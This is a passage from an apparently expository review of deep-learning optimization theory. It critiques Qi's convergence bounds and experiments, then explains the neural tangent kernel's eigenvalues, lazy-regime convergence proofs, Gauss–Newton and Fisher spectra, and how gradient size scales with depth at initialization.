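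The proof splits the training loss into the batch and the rest. A step lowers the batch loss by at least $\|g_B\|^2/(4\beta)$ and raises the average loss of the other examples by at most $M$. Weighting the two parts by their share of the data gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,F(\theta_{k+1}) - F(\theta_k) \;\le\; \frac{n-m}{n}\,M - \frac{m}{4\beta n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_B\|^2.$$

The loss can't fall below zero, so the average squared batch gradient over $T$ steps is at most $4\beta n F(\theta_0)/(mT)$ plus the remainder containing $M$. Increasing $T$ shrinks the first term but not the remainder.

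With one example per batch, the left side of the theorem is the gradient energy and the remainder is $4\beta(n-1)M$. To see how large this is, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the chosen example and $\bar g$ the average gradient of the others. To first order, the step changes the others' average loss by $-g_i\cdot\bar g/(2\beta)$. The remainder is then roughly

$$2(n-1)\,|g_i\cdot\bar g|,$$

taken at whichever step makes it largest. Suppose that every example's gradient has squared length $G$ and that $|g_i\cdot \bar g|$ reaches $cG$. The theorem can only guarantee a gradient energy below $G$ if $c$ is less than $1/(2(n-1))$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, that is about 0.00001. Since all the images pass through the same weights, such near-perfect independence is implausible.

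Qi suggests lowering the learning rate to reduce $M$. This reduces $M$ roughly in proportion, but it also reduces progress on the batch in the same proportion, so the remainder improves by a factor of about two at most. Qi's other suggestions, sparser connections and parameters that fewer examples share, address the cause. If each example has its own parameters, $M$ is zero, but the network is just a lookup table.

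$M$ also counts decreases in the loss outside the batch, which help training. If the training set is $n$ copies of one example, every step lowers the loss on all the copies, so training is as easy as fitting a single example. Yet $M$ is large, because the loss outside the batch changes as much as the loss inside it. The proof only requires a bound on increases, and a version of $M$ that ignored decreases would be zero here.

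Larger batches don't fix the guarantee. If the batch is the full dataset, the remainder disappears, but the theorem then applies to the averaged gradient, which is zero at the local minimum $t=0$. For batch sizes between one and the full dataset, converting the bound on the batch gradient into a bound on the gradient energy multiplies the bound by up to $m(n-1)/(n-m)$, so the remainder is again $4\beta(n-1)M$, whatever the batch size.

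The August theorem replaces $M$ with a measure of gradient noise. For ordinary SGD with step size $1/\beta$, it says that the smallest expected squared batch gradient over $T$ steps satisfies

$$\min_{k<T}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_B\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\beta\,(F(\theta_0)-F_*)}{T} + 2\sigma^2,$$

where $F_*$ is the lowest possible training loss and $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the batch gradient around the averaged gradient. With one example per batch, the gradient energy is exactly the squared length of the averaged gradient plus this variance. The theorem drives down the first part and leaves room for the second, which is the disagreement between examples. At $t=0$ in the two-example model, the averaged gradient is zero and the variance is 1, so the disagreement makes up all of the gradient energy.

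Qi accepts this limit, writing in the August paper that the gradient energy need not converge to zero and that "the existing assumptions do not guarantee convergence to the global minimum". But Qi still treats the theorem as showing that SGD reduces the gradient energy and therefore the loss. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that SGD makes progress until the gradients of different examples mostly cancel. It does not settle the original question of whether the loss is low by then.

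### What happens to the eigenvalues during training

The arguments for healthy eigenvalues rely mainly on random initialization, large parameter counts and skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. They mostly concern the network before training. In the February paper, Qi concedes that SGD may undo the advantage, because small batches reduce the gradient energy but also suppress the eigenvalues, which weakens the link between gradient energy and loss. In August, Qi conjectured that this trade-off helps explain why non-convex problems are hard in general.

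The February paper's argument for the concession is too strong. The gradient of one example, $J^\top e$, can shrink because the Jacobian $J$ shrinks, $e$ shrinks, or $e$ turns towards a direction in which $J^\top$ is small. A network can fit its data while $J$ hardly changes, so Qi is wrong to infer that the Jacobian must shrink. The August paper says only that the entries of the structure matrix *may* become smaller.

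They certainly can. Take one example with target 1 and the output $f = ab$, a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer. Its structure matrix is $a^2+b^2$. Starting from $a=1$ and $b=-1$, gradient descent moves both weights towards zero at the same rate:

| $a$ | $b$ | Loss | Gradient energy | Structure matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.5 |
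| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.510 | 0.0204 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

There is only one example, so gradients cannot cancel across examples, and the gradient energy goes to zero. The loss stops at 0.5 because the structure matrix also goes to zero. A random start would almost never satisfy $a=-b$ exactly, and from a slightly different start gradient descent eventually leaves the origin and fits the target. But training can still take many steps if it starts close to that line, and this cannot be predicted from the initial structure matrix of 2.

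In networks whose output layer keeps $\lambda_{\min}$ at 1 or above, SGD may lower the eigenvalues towards 1 but not below it. Under squared error, the gradient energy is then at least twice the loss at every step, so a run that stalls at high loss must also have high gradient energy. In these networks, the eigenvalues stay away from zero whether training succeeds or fails, and the two outcomes differ in whether the gradient energy falls.

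Under cross-entropy, the smallest predicted probability in the upper bound also changes during training. It approaches zero as a classifier becomes confident, so the bound can become loose while training is succeeding.

### Experiments on the bounds

Qi's August paper tracks the bounds during training on six datasets. The image datasets are CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). The text datasets are TREC (questions labeled by type) and SST-2 (film-review sentences labeled by sentiment). The networks include LeNet, a small convolutional network; ResNet-18, which has skip connections; and ViT, a transformer that processes images as patches. Qi also tried several loss functions.

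During training, Qi recorded the logarithm of the loss together with two other curves,

$$\log\|\nabla\ell\|^2 - \log\lambda_{\min} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\|\nabla\ell\|^2 - \log\lambda_{\max},$$

which are the upper and lower bounds without their constants. Qi then computed the correlation between the loss curve and each bound curve in sliding windows of 50 steps. The correlations approached 1 as training went on, and the gap between the bounds narrowed.

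The February experiments used LeNet, ResNet-18 and ViT on the two CIFAR datasets and on subsets of 16 images, with windows of four steps. The bounds, applied there to the squared prediction error, held for every combination of network, dataset and loss. The inequalities are theorems, so a violation would have pointed to a bug.

The high correlations are also largely a matter of algebra. For squared error,

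$$\log \ell = \log\|\nabla\ell\|^2 - \log(2\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{e^\top A_x e}{\|e\|^2},$$

and $\rho$ always lies between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$. The distance between the loss curve and either bound curve can therefore vary only within a range set by the condition number. If the condition number stays near 10 while the loss changes a thousandfold, the curves have to move together. This would be just as true if the loss were rising. In the two-example model, each example's loss curve and bound curves differ only by a constant, so their correlation is exactly 1 even in a run that is on its way to the bad minimum at $t=0$.

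A correlation also can't show that a bound is tight, although Qi reads the results that way. A bound that is always a thousand times the loss has a correlation of 1 with it. Short windows are a problem too, because with four points of unrelated, normally distributed data, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. A high correlation in a single window is therefore weak evidence, though a long run of values near 1 isn't due to chance.

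In a more informative comparison in the February paper, Qi correlated the squared prediction error with the gradient energy alone and found a weaker relation than with the bounds. On the 16-image subsets, the correlation with gradient energy approached 1 once the eigenvalues had settled. This suggests that the eigenvalues change enough during training to affect how gradient energy translates into error, but it doesn't show that healthier eigenvalues caused any network to train better.

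The August paper also includes a false-label test, meant to show that the bounds are not trivial. Qi trained networks on the true labels, then calculated the loss and the bounds for randomly assigned wrong labels. The gradient energy was very large and the loss no longer tracked the bounds closely, which Qi takes as evidence of a mechanism specific to training on true labels. But the structure matrix doesn't depend on the label, so it was identical in both conditions and only the error $e$ differed. Under cross-entropy, the loss of a confident wrong prediction can grow without limit while $e$ stays bounded, and that alone could break the correlation.

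Qi acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, that the bounds are uninformative when $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, and that the analysis does not cover generalization.

A more serious limitation is that Qi picked the hyperparameters to ensure convergence, so there were no failed runs to compare with the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues differed widely in the depth experiments, which used custom networks of up to 100 repeated modules, but Qi measured them only at initialization. The custom networks in the training experiments were one module deep. The paper also lists ResNets with up to 152 layers in its experimental design, but presents training curves only for the 18-layer version. The experiments therefore leave open whether networks with worse structure matrices fail more often.

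## The neural tangent kernel, which covers the whole training set

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) contains the structure matrices and also the effects that examples have on one another through shared parameters, which the structure matrices leave out. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced it in 2018 to analyze networks of infinite width, but the definition applies to any network.

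Write $J(x_i)$ for the parameter Jacobian of training example $x_i$, and stack the $n$ Jacobians into one tall matrix $\mathcal J$ with $nd$ rows and $P$ columns. The kernel is

$$K=\mathcal J\mathcal J^\top=\begin{pmatrix} A_{x_1} & J(x_1)J(x_2)^\top & \cdots\\ J(x_2)J(x_1)^\top & A_{x_2} & \cdots\\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots\end{pmatrix}.$$

The structure matrices are the diagonal blocks of the neural tangent kernel. The other blocks determine how learning one example affects another. If gradient descent takes one step on example $j$ alone, the parameters change by $-\eta J(x_j)^\top e_j$, so the outputs for example $i$ change by about $-\eta J(x_i)J(x_j)^\top e_j$, where $J(x_i)J(x_j)^\top$ is block $(i,j)$.

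For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, the matrix has 500,000 rows and takes up a terabyte at four bytes per entry.

For a unit vector that is zero outside the block of example $x$, $v^\top K v$ equals $v^\top A_x v$. The extreme eigenvalues of $K$ must therefore enclose those of every block:

$$\lambda_{\min}(K)\le\lambda_{\min}(A_x)\le\lambda_{\max}(A_x)\le\lambda_{\max}(K).$$

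A well-conditioned kernel guarantees well-conditioned structure matrices, but the converse is false.

### From the full gradient to exponential decay

Let $e$ now stand for the errors of all $n$ examples, stacked into one vector. The gradient of the training loss is the average of the examples' gradients, which is $\mathcal J^\top e/n$. Its squared length is

$$\|\nabla F\|^2=\frac{e^\top K e}{n^2}.$$

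The gradient energy uses only the diagonal blocks of $K$. The off-diagonal blocks account for the cancellation between examples that the gradient energy misses.

For squared error, $F=\|e\|^2/(2n)$. Since $e^\top Ke\ge\lambda_{\min}(K)\|e\|^2$,

$$\|\nabla F\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{2\lambda_{\min}(K)}{n}\,F.$$

This is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2021) states it for a loss summed over the examples, so its version has no $n$. Wherever $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is positive, a zero gradient implies zero loss, so there are no bad local minima there, even if the loss isn't convex.

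Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla F\|^2$. Inserting the inequality and integrating gives

$$F(t)\;\le\;F(0)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{n}\int_0^t\lambda_{\min}(K(s))\,ds\right).$$

If $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ stays above some $\lambda_*>0$, the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda_*t/n}$. Each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta\le 1/\beta$ multiplies the loss by at most $1-\eta\lambda_*/n$, where $\beta$ again limits how fast the gradient changes.

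The loss can stall above zero even if $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is positive at every moment, because $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ might shrink too fast. This happened to the two-layer model $f=ab$, which started at $a=1$ and $b=-1$ and stalled at a loss of 0.5. Its kernel $K$ is its only structure matrix, $a^2+b^2$, and the bound holds with equality. $K$ is always positive, but its integral over all time is only $\ln 2$, so the loss never falls below $e^{-2\ln 2}=1/4$ of its initial value.

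For cross-entropy, the bound from the smallest predicted probability gives $\|\nabla F\|^2\ge p_{\min}\lambda_{\min}(K)F/n$, where $p_{\min}$ is now the smallest over the whole training set. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only as the parameters grow without limit, which makes the kernel drift, as Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) note in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. The convergence proofs below use squared error.

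### Training one eigenvector at a time

Under gradient flow with squared error, the errors obey

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-\frac1n\,K e.$$

Suppose $K$ stays fixed. Let $v_k$ be its eigenvectors, $\lambda_k$ its eigenvalues, and $c_k=v_k^\top e$ the part of the error along $v_k$. The equation then splits into $nd$ separate ones, with solutions

$$c_k(t)=c_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t/n},\qquad F(t)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k c_k(0)^2\,e^{-2\lambda_k t/n}.$$

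The closed-form solution requires a constant $K$, but Fan and Wang (2020) point out in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* that when $K$ changes, each $\lambda_k$ still sets the instantaneous rate of decay along its eigenvector.

With finite steps, gradient descent multiplies $c_k$ by $1-\eta\lambda_k/n$. This is the earlier quadratic with curvatures $\lambda_k/n$, so the step size must satisfy

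$$\eta<\frac{2n}{\lambda_{\max}(K)}.$$

At half this limit, the fastest component disappears in one step, while the slowest is multiplied by $1-1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $K$. Reducing the slowest component a hundredfold then takes about $4.6\kappa$ steps. Multiplying $K$ by ten would not help, because the largest safe step size would become ten times smaller. The number of training steps therefore depends on $\kappa$ rather than on $\lambda_{\min}$ alone.

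The result is specific to gradient descent. Newton's method rescales the directions, so a poorly conditioned NTK does not slow it at infinite width with a small enough regularizer, as *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) proves.

As with the quadratic, the condition number describes only the worst case. Suppose 99% of the initial squared error lies along eigenvectors with $\lambda/n=1$ and 1% along eigenvectors with $\lambda/n=0.001$. At $t=5$, the bound based on $\lambda_{\min}$ still allows 99% of the initial loss, but the actual loss has fallen to 1% of its initial value. According to *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026), the standard bound is exponential in principle but typically decays too slowly to match the fast convergence seen in practice. A bound based on how the labels align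 with the eigenvectors is tighter.

### Two examples with the same gradient

Take two examples with one output each, and suppose their parameter gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is $\rho$. Then

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For every $\rho$, both structure matrices equal 1, the best possible value for conditioning. The eigenvalues of $K$ are $1+\rho$ for the direction $(1,1)$, where the two errors are equal, and $1-\rho$ for $(1,-1)$, where they are opposite. The table uses half the largest stable step size, so the part of the error along $(1,1)$ disappears in one step.

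| Cosine $\rho$ | Structure matrices | Eigenvalues of $K$ | Condition number | Steps to shrink the difference 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 and 1 | 1.9 and 0.1 | 19 | 86 |
| 0.99 | 1 and 1 | 1.99 and 0.01 | 199 | 915 |
| 0.999 | 1 and 1 | 1.999 and 0.001 | 1,999 | 9,204 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 | infinite | never |

When $\rho=1$, both examples have the same gradient and $K$ is singular. Opposite errors then cancel in the full gradient, as they did at the one-parameter model's bad local minimum.

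Deep networks always have some gradients that are shared across examples. For instance, the derivative with respect to an output bias is 1 on every example. In a network with one output, this bias adds 1 to every entry of $K$, which contributes $n$ along the direction in which all examples have the same error and nothing along any orthogonal direction. The bias can correct the average output but cannot change the difference between the outputs for two inputs, so the lower bound of 1 on $\lambda_{\min}(A_x)$ does not carry over to $\lambda_{\min}(K)$.

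With many examples, even mild overlap is enough to spoil the conditioning. Suppose all $n$ gradients have squared length $s$, with an average cosine of $\rho$ between pairs. The unit vector with equal entries gives $v^\top Kv=s\,(1+(n-1)\rho)$, so $\lambda_{\max}$ is at least that large. The eigenvalues average $s$, so $\lambda_{\min}$ is at most $s$, and

$$\kappa\;\ge\;1+(n-1)\rho.$$

For 50,000 examples with an average cosine of 0.1, the condition number is at least 5,000.

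The kernel is also singular whenever there are fewer parameters than rows. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, so $K$ has 1.28 billion rows. If the classifier has 25 million parameters, at least 98% of the eigenvalues are zero. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality then guarantees nothing, although training can still succeed if the error has little weight along the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues. Two copies of the same image with the same label make $K$ singular but don't hinder training, because their errors are always equal, whereas no network can fit both copies if their labels differ.

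### Why very wide networks converge

Turning the inequality into a convergence theorem requires showing that $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is positive at initialization and stays positive during training. The standard proof does this by making the network so wide that the kernel hardly changes. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a complete version in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof.

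Zhu's tanh theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\tanh(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

trained by gradient flow on a squared error summed over the examples. The biases stay frozen. Each unit starts with a twin that has the same input weights and the opposite output weight, $+1$ or $-1$, so the network initially outputs zero and the initial error is $-y$.

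The proof has three parts:

1. **The kernel starts positive.** At initialization, $K$ is an average of $N/2$ independent random matrices, one per pair of units. Zhu assumes that the expected kernel has a smallest eigenvalue of at least $\lambda_0>0$. For a large enough $N$, the actual kernel is close to the expected one, and $\lambda_{\min}(K)\ge\lambda_0/2$ with high probability.
2. **Each unit moves little.** While $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ stays above $\lambda_0/4$, the error shrinks exponentially. The factor $1/\sqrt N$ keeps the speed of each unit below a constant times $\sqrt n\,\|e\|/\sqrt N$. Adding up a speed that decays exponentially gives a finite distance, at most a constant times $\sqrt n\,\|y\|/(\lambda_0\sqrt N)$.
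3. **The kernel stays positive.** Small movements of the units change $K$ only slightly. For a large enough $N$, the change is too small to bring $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ down to $\lambda_0/4$.

Parts 2 and 3 each rely on the other. To break the circle, suppose $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ reaches $\lambda_0/4$ for the first time at time $T$. Until then part 2 applies, so the units have moved too little for that to happen, which is a contradiction. There is no such $T$, and

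$$\|e(t)\|^2\le\|y\|^2e^{-\lambda_0t/2}$$

at all times.

The outputs can reach their targets even though no unit moves far, because the units' small effects add up. Each unit moves a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$, and the output multiplies its effect by another $1/\sqrt N$, so each unit contributes order $1/N$ and all $N$ together contribute order 1. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the same pattern in the hidden activities of wide ReLU networks, where the change in any single unit vanishes as the width grows but the length of the whole vector of changes does not. Training with an almost constant kernel is called the lazy regime.

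Zhu calculated the widths the proof requires for random inputs on a sphere and a failure probability of 1%, using numerical estimates of $\lambda_0$. For 16 examples in eight dimensions, $\lambda_0$ was between 0.048 and 0.066, so part 1 of the proof requires about 200 million units and part 3 requires between 2.5 and 5.4 quadrillion. For 32 examples in 16 dimensions, part 3 requires at least 10 quadrillion. A sharper statistical estimate can reduce the width for the concentration step by a factor of about 36 to 53 in the smaller case, but this would not change the overall requirement, which comes from the kernel's drift.

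Other proofs require less width. Tsipory and colleagues compare the required widths, leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of depth. For deep networks, the widths range from $n^{24}$ in an early proof for SGD to $n^2$ in one wide layer. Even $n^2$ would be 2.5 billion units for CIFAR-10. Stronger assumptions on the data lower the requirement much further. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) cites a 2021 result in which the required width grows only like a power of $\log n$ if the data satisfy a margin assumption.

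It is possible to prove that $K$ stays positive without showing that the parameters move little. Tsipory and colleagues do this by adding random noise to gradient flow, along with weight decay that pulls the parameters towards zero. They match the weight decay to the initial distribution, which lets them bound the probability of any event during training in terms of its probability at initialization. A nearly singular kernel is exponentially unlikely at initialization, so it stays unlikely even if the parameters travel far. The expected loss then falls exponentially to a floor set by the noise. This approach needs more width, about $n^2$ for one hidden layer and $n^3$ for deeper networks under standard scaling. In their experiments with a shallow network, the parameter Jacobian turned substantially away from its initial direction, while the smallest eigenvalue of a related matrix of hidden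 activities stayed positive.

The guarantees are weaker for ordinary gradient descent outside the lazy regime. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves convergence only to the neighborhood of a stationary point, though it requires just one wide block near the output and allows larger steps and movements. It separately shows that exact stationary points outside a "bad set" of parameters are global minima.

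### How large is the smallest eigenvalue at initialization?

The layer formula for the structure matrix extends to pairs of examples. For a network with one output, let $z_i^{l-1}$ be the activity entering layer $l$ on example $i$, and $g_i^l$ the gradient of the output with respect to $h^l$. Then

$$K_{ij}=\sum_{l=1}^L\left(z_i^{l-1}\cdot z_j^{l-1}+1\right)\left(g_i^l\cdot g_j^l\right),$$

where the 1 comes from the biases. No layer can lower $\lambda_{\min}(K)$, so one good layer is enough. By a theorem of Issai Schur, a layer's contribution to $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of activity products $z_i^{l-1}\cdot z_j^{l-1}$, times the smallest $\|g_i^l\|^2$ of any example. The first factor is positive exactly when the $n$ activity vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least $n$ units.

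Nguyen and colleagues proved that roughly $n$ units, up to logarithmic factors, are also enough. Their result covers deep ReLU networks with fixed depth and no biases, and random data from a family that includes Gaussian inputs and uniform points on a sphere. Only one layer needs to be that wide. It can be anywhere in the network, and the other layers can be much narrower. With He's initialization and inputs whose squared length is comparable to their dimension, $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ grows in proportion to the width of the widest layer, as long as that layer is wider than the input. An earlier approach, comparing the finite network with its infinite-width limit, would need about $n^4$ units in every hidden layer.

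Fewer than $n$ units can be enough, because the gradients can be linearly independent even when the activities are not. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) cites a 2022 proof that layers of about $\sqrt n$ units suffice for smooth activation functions. Two neighboring layers of that size have about $n$ weights between them, close to the minimum that parameter counting allows.

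These results assume that the data are random and that their dimension grows with $n$. Karhadkar and colleagues replaced this with a condition on the distance between inputs. If $x_i$ and $x_k$ are the two closest training inputs, then

$$\lambda_{\min}(K)\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)-\nabla_\theta f(x_k)\|^2,$$

which follows from testing $K$ on the vector with $1/\sqrt2$ for one example and $-1/\sqrt2$ for the other. Nearly identical inputs have nearly identical gradients, so they force $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ towards zero at any width.

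For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs of length 1, the upper bound is proportional to the smallest distance $\delta'$ between two inputs. The gradients at these two inputs differ mainly because some ReLU units are on for one input and off for the other, and the share of such units is proportional to the distance. The lower bound is proportional to $\delta^2$, up to logarithms and a factor of about $d_0^{-3}$, where $d_0$ is the input dimension and $\delta$ is the smallest distance from any input to another input or the negative of another input. Both bounds are for a network that divides its output by $\sqrt N$, so the eigenvalue doesn't grow with width as it does in the result by Nguyen and colleagues.

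For deeper networks whose layers don't widen towards the output, the lower bound becomes proportional to $\delta^4$. The upper bound grows with $L$ and no longer depends on the distance between inputs, so the effect of near-duplicates in deep networks remains unclear.

For $n$ random points on a sphere, the shallow bounds put $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ between about $n^{-4/(d_0-1)}$ and $n^{-2/(d_0-1)}$. With 10,000 points in three dimensions, the range is $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$. In 1,000 dimensions, both powers are above 0.96, because random points in high dimensions are far apart. Real datasets may contain close pairs in any dimension. St-Arnaud and colleagues point out that the separation between points can shrink as a dataset grows, which would push the smallest eigenvalue towards zero.

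Fan and Wang studied the rest of the spectrum for networks with smooth activation functions and hidden layers whose width grows in proportion to $n$. They assumed nearly perpendicular inputs and activation functions that average to zero on Gaussian inputs. Under these assumptions, the histogram of the eigenvalues of $K$ at initialization converges to a fixed shape, which agreed with the spectra they computed for synthetic data and CIFAR-10 images. In the limit, a nonlinear activation function adds a positive multiple of the identity matrix, which lifts the bulk of the eigenvalues away from zero. But the histogram can converge even if a few eigenvalues lie outside the limiting range, so the result does not determine $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ or the condition number.

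### The same eigenvalues in parameter space

The kernel has one row per output of each example. The Gauss–Newton matrix contains the same information with one row per parameter:

$$G=\frac1n\,\mathcal J^\top\mathcal J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(x_i)^\top J(x_i).$$

If $Kv=\lambda v$ with $\lambda>0$, multiplying by $\mathcal J^\top$ gives $G(\mathcal J^\top v)=(\lambda/n)\,\mathcal J^\top v$. The nonzero eigenvalues of $G$ are therefore those of $K$ divided by $n$. For squared error, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) is $G$ plus a term that multiplies each error by the second derivatives of the corresponding output. That term vanishes when the network fits the data, and it is small in very wide networks because their outputs are almost linear in the parameters. In both cases, the step-size limit $2n/\lambda_{\max}(K)$ is the usual limit of 2 divided by the Hessian's largest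 eigenvalue.

The Fisher information matrix is the average of the gradient of the log-probability times its own transpose, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. If squared error stands for Gaussian noise of variance 1 around the outputs, the Fisher matrix equals $G$. For cross-entropy, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(x_i)^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\right)J(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. These weights generally change the eigenvalues. They are simple if the network starts by giving all $d$ classes equal probability. The middle matrix then multiplies vectors whose entries add up to zero by $1/d$ and removes the constant direction.

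Most results on these spectra at initialization are for idealized cases. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) lists calculations of the mean, variance and maximum of the Fisher eigenvalues for very wide networks, and of the whole distribution for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian weights and inputs. Earlier measurements in classifiers had found a bulk of eigenvalues with a few large outliers. Papyan traced the largest Fisher outlier to the average of the gradients over all classes. This outlier reflects the same kind of overlap that makes $\lambda_{\max}(K)$ large when the examples' gradients have a positive average cosine.

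Networks without activation functions allow an explicit bound at any parameters. Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, considered the network $f(x)=W^2W^1x$ with a hidden layer wider than both the input and the output. They showed that

$$\kappa(G)\;\le\;\kappa(\Sigma)\;\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2(W^2)+\sigma_{\max}^2(W^1)}{\sigma_{\min}^2(W^2)+\sigma_{\min}^2(W^1)},$$

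where $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ describes the spread of the inputs and $\sigma$ denotes singular values. With Gaussian weights, 64 inputs and 64 outputs, random-matrix theory puts the fraction at about 9 for width 256 and 1.7 for width 4,096. Extra width thus removes the ill-conditioning that comes from the random weights but leaves the part that comes from the inputs.

Zhao and colleagues count only the nonzero eigenvalues of $G$, since gradient descent never moves along eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero. Their condition number therefore measures how fast training approaches the best loss it can reach, but not how low that loss is. Training can converge quickly to a high loss if part of the error lies along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue zero, as happens when a linear network is trained on targets that are not linear in the inputs.

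In 2024 they also tested a nonlinear network, a 20-layer ResNet. They removed up to 80% of its weights at initialization, choosing the smallest in each layer, and trained it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Heavier pruning raised the condition number of $G$ and made the training loss fall more slowly. Pruning also changes the size of the signal and the number of parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning.

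## How gradients shrink or grow with depth

The two factors in the layer formula for the structure matrix are the squared activity entering a layer and the output's squared response to that layer. Both can shrink or grow exponentially with depth. In a wide random network, short recursions predict the rate.

### The signal on the way up

Suppose every hidden layer has width $N$. Draw each weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and each bias from one with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Let $q^l = \|h^l\|^2/N$ be the mean squared entry of $h^l$. Each entry is a sum of $N$ activities, each times its own random weight, plus a bias. Squaring the sum and averaging over the weights removes the cross terms, which leaves $\sigma_w^2$ times the mean squared activity, plus $\sigma_b^2$. When $N$ is large, the entries of $h^{l-1}$ are nearly Gaussian with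 variance $q^{l-1}$, so

$$q^l = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\left(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,u\right)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $u$ is a standard Gaussian number. ReLU removes the negative half of a symmetric distribution, so for ReLU the recursion is $q^l = \tfrac12\sigma_w^2\,q^{l-1} + \sigma_b^2$. For tanh, $q^l$ approaches a fixed value $q^*$. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, found that this often takes only about four layers, and that the recursion closely matched simulated tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer.

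### The gradient on the way down

Write $\delta^l$ for the derivative of one example's loss with respect to $h^l$. Backpropagation gives

$$\delta^l_j = \phi'(h^l_j)\sum_i W^{l+1}_{ij}\,\delta^{l+1}_i.$$

Squaring and averaging again removes the cross terms. The mean squared entry of $\delta^l$ is therefore that of $\delta^{l+1}$ times the per-layer gradient factor

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi'\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,u\right)^2\right].$$

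After $L$ layers, the squared gradient has changed by a factor of $\chi^L$.

This derivation treats the weights used in the backward pass as independent of those that produced the activities, although they are the same weights. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues made this approximation in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) and tested the prediction on MNIST with random networks of 240 layers and width 300. The squared gradients shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates.

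For ReLU, $\phi'$ is 1 for half the units and 0 for the other half, so $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$ whatever the size of the signal.

| Initialization of a ReLU network | $\sigma_w^2$ | $\chi$ | Squared gradient after 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's default for linear layers | 1/3 | 1/6 | $2.7\times10^{-16}$ |
| Xavier, equal widths | 1 | 1/2 | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| He | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice He's variance | 4 | 2 | $1.0\times10^{6}$ |

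According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, a linear layer with $N_{\text{in}}$ inputs starts with weights drawn uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{N_{\text{in}}}$ and $1/\sqrt{N_{\text{in}}}$. These weights have variance $1/(3N_{\text{in}})$, so $\sigma_w^2=1/3$. Glorot and Bengio criticized this uniform rule in 2010 as the standard heuristic of the time. The code can mislead because it calls a function named after Kaiming He. According to a comment in Debian's *linear.py*, a copy of the PyTorch source file, calling that function with the argument $\sqrt5$ reproduces the uniform rule. In the general formula by He and colleagues, the argument is the activation function's slope $a$ for negative inputs, and the signal is stable when $\tfrac12(1+a^2)\sigma_w^2=1$. Setting $a=\sqrt5$ gives $\sigma_w^2=1/3$, whereas ReLU has $a=0$ and needs $\sigma_w^2=2$.

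Initializing weights with a fixed standard deviation can also shrink gradients. He and colleagues calculated that in a network with ten convolutional layers and weights of standard deviation 0.01, the gradient reaching the second of these layers would be about 17,000 times smaller than with their own rule. But training does not stop at any particular gradient size. Their 22-layer ReLU network trained from Xavier's initialization even though $\chi^{22}$ is only $2.4\times10^{-7}$.

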